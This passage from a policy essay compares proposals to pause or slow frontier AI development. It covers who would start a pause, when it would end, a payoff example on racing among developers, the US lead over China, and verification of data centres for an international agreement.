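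| Proposal | Who would start it | On what evidence | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, as reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project | Leading developers in several countries, by agreement | AI improves itself faster than society can manage | When society and safety research have caught up |
| Open letter, as reported by thezvi | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
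| AI Futures Project | US government | AI fully automates software engineering, or possibly sooner | The US speeds up if China is about to overtake it, or an international agreement takes over |
| Institute for Progress | US government and companies | Automated research crosses a threshold set in advance | When further automation is safe enough |
| Bostrom's pause by the leading developer | The developer | It has a system powerful enough to launch | At the latest, when a rival catches up |

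The Institute for Progress comes closest to the planning that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu, because it would agree on the evidence and the response beforehand. But it has not chosen the thresholds, and crossing one would only lead officials to consider acting. The AI Futures Project is more definite about when to begin. Its members' median estimates for when software engineering will be automated range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strong measures are worthwhile yet. They all favour a moderate trial now so that regulators can learn to enforce the rules.

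The proposals are vaguer about how a slowdown ends. A pause that lasts until safety research has caught up could last indefinitely if nobody defines "caught up". Bostrom warns of this, and also that computing power could accumulate during a pause and make progress leap ahead afterwards. Learn-then-replay avoids the leap only if someone makes the developer keep to its old pace, using a fraction of its computing power. A written test for when to resume, and a speed limit afterwards, would address both problems.

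### If rivals continue

The main objection to any pause is that competitors would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing support for a slowdown among AI developers, none of which can slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether AI developers face this dilemma depends on how they value the lead.

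Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two developers 100 units. Its probability is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 35% if both race. A developer that races alone gains a lead worth 10 units, and the other loses 10. The first developer can expect these results:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | −10 | −40 |
| Race | −20 | −35 |

Each developer does best here by doing what its rival does, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and two developers that could check on each other would have no reason to cheat. But if the lead were worth 25 units, racing alone would bring −5, which is better than the −10 from slowing down together. Each would then race regardless of what the other did, and an agreement would also need penalties. Evidence that the danger is real can therefore make penalties unnecessary, so that each developer needs only assurance that the other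 will slow down.

A federal law could solve either problem among American companies by binding them all. It would also address the argument in OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide the pace of AI. The Institute for Progress thinks the government could enforce domestic rules today through the threat of legal action, without new technology.

China is the harder case. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and methods. On the simplest reckoning, a leader with a one-year margin could halt for a year or work at half speed for two. The group also argues that racing gains little if China can steal the results. A slower pace could even lengthen the lead if companies used the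 time to improve their security.

These arguments support only a limited delay. The size of the lead is uncertain, and a government that overestimates it may discover the mistake only after a rival has caught up. That rival may also take fewer precautions, in which case the pause would have moved the danger elsewhere. The best use of a short lead depends on when safety research is most productive, and Bostrom and Gan disagree about that.

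A longer delay needs an agreement between countries. The Anthropic Institute accepts this, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the necessary arms control as extremely complex. Each country would have to confirm that the other's data centres were not secretly training stronger models. To make this possible, the Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and testing equipment, and the AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor network traffic. Governments could start on both now, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is or slowing AI development.
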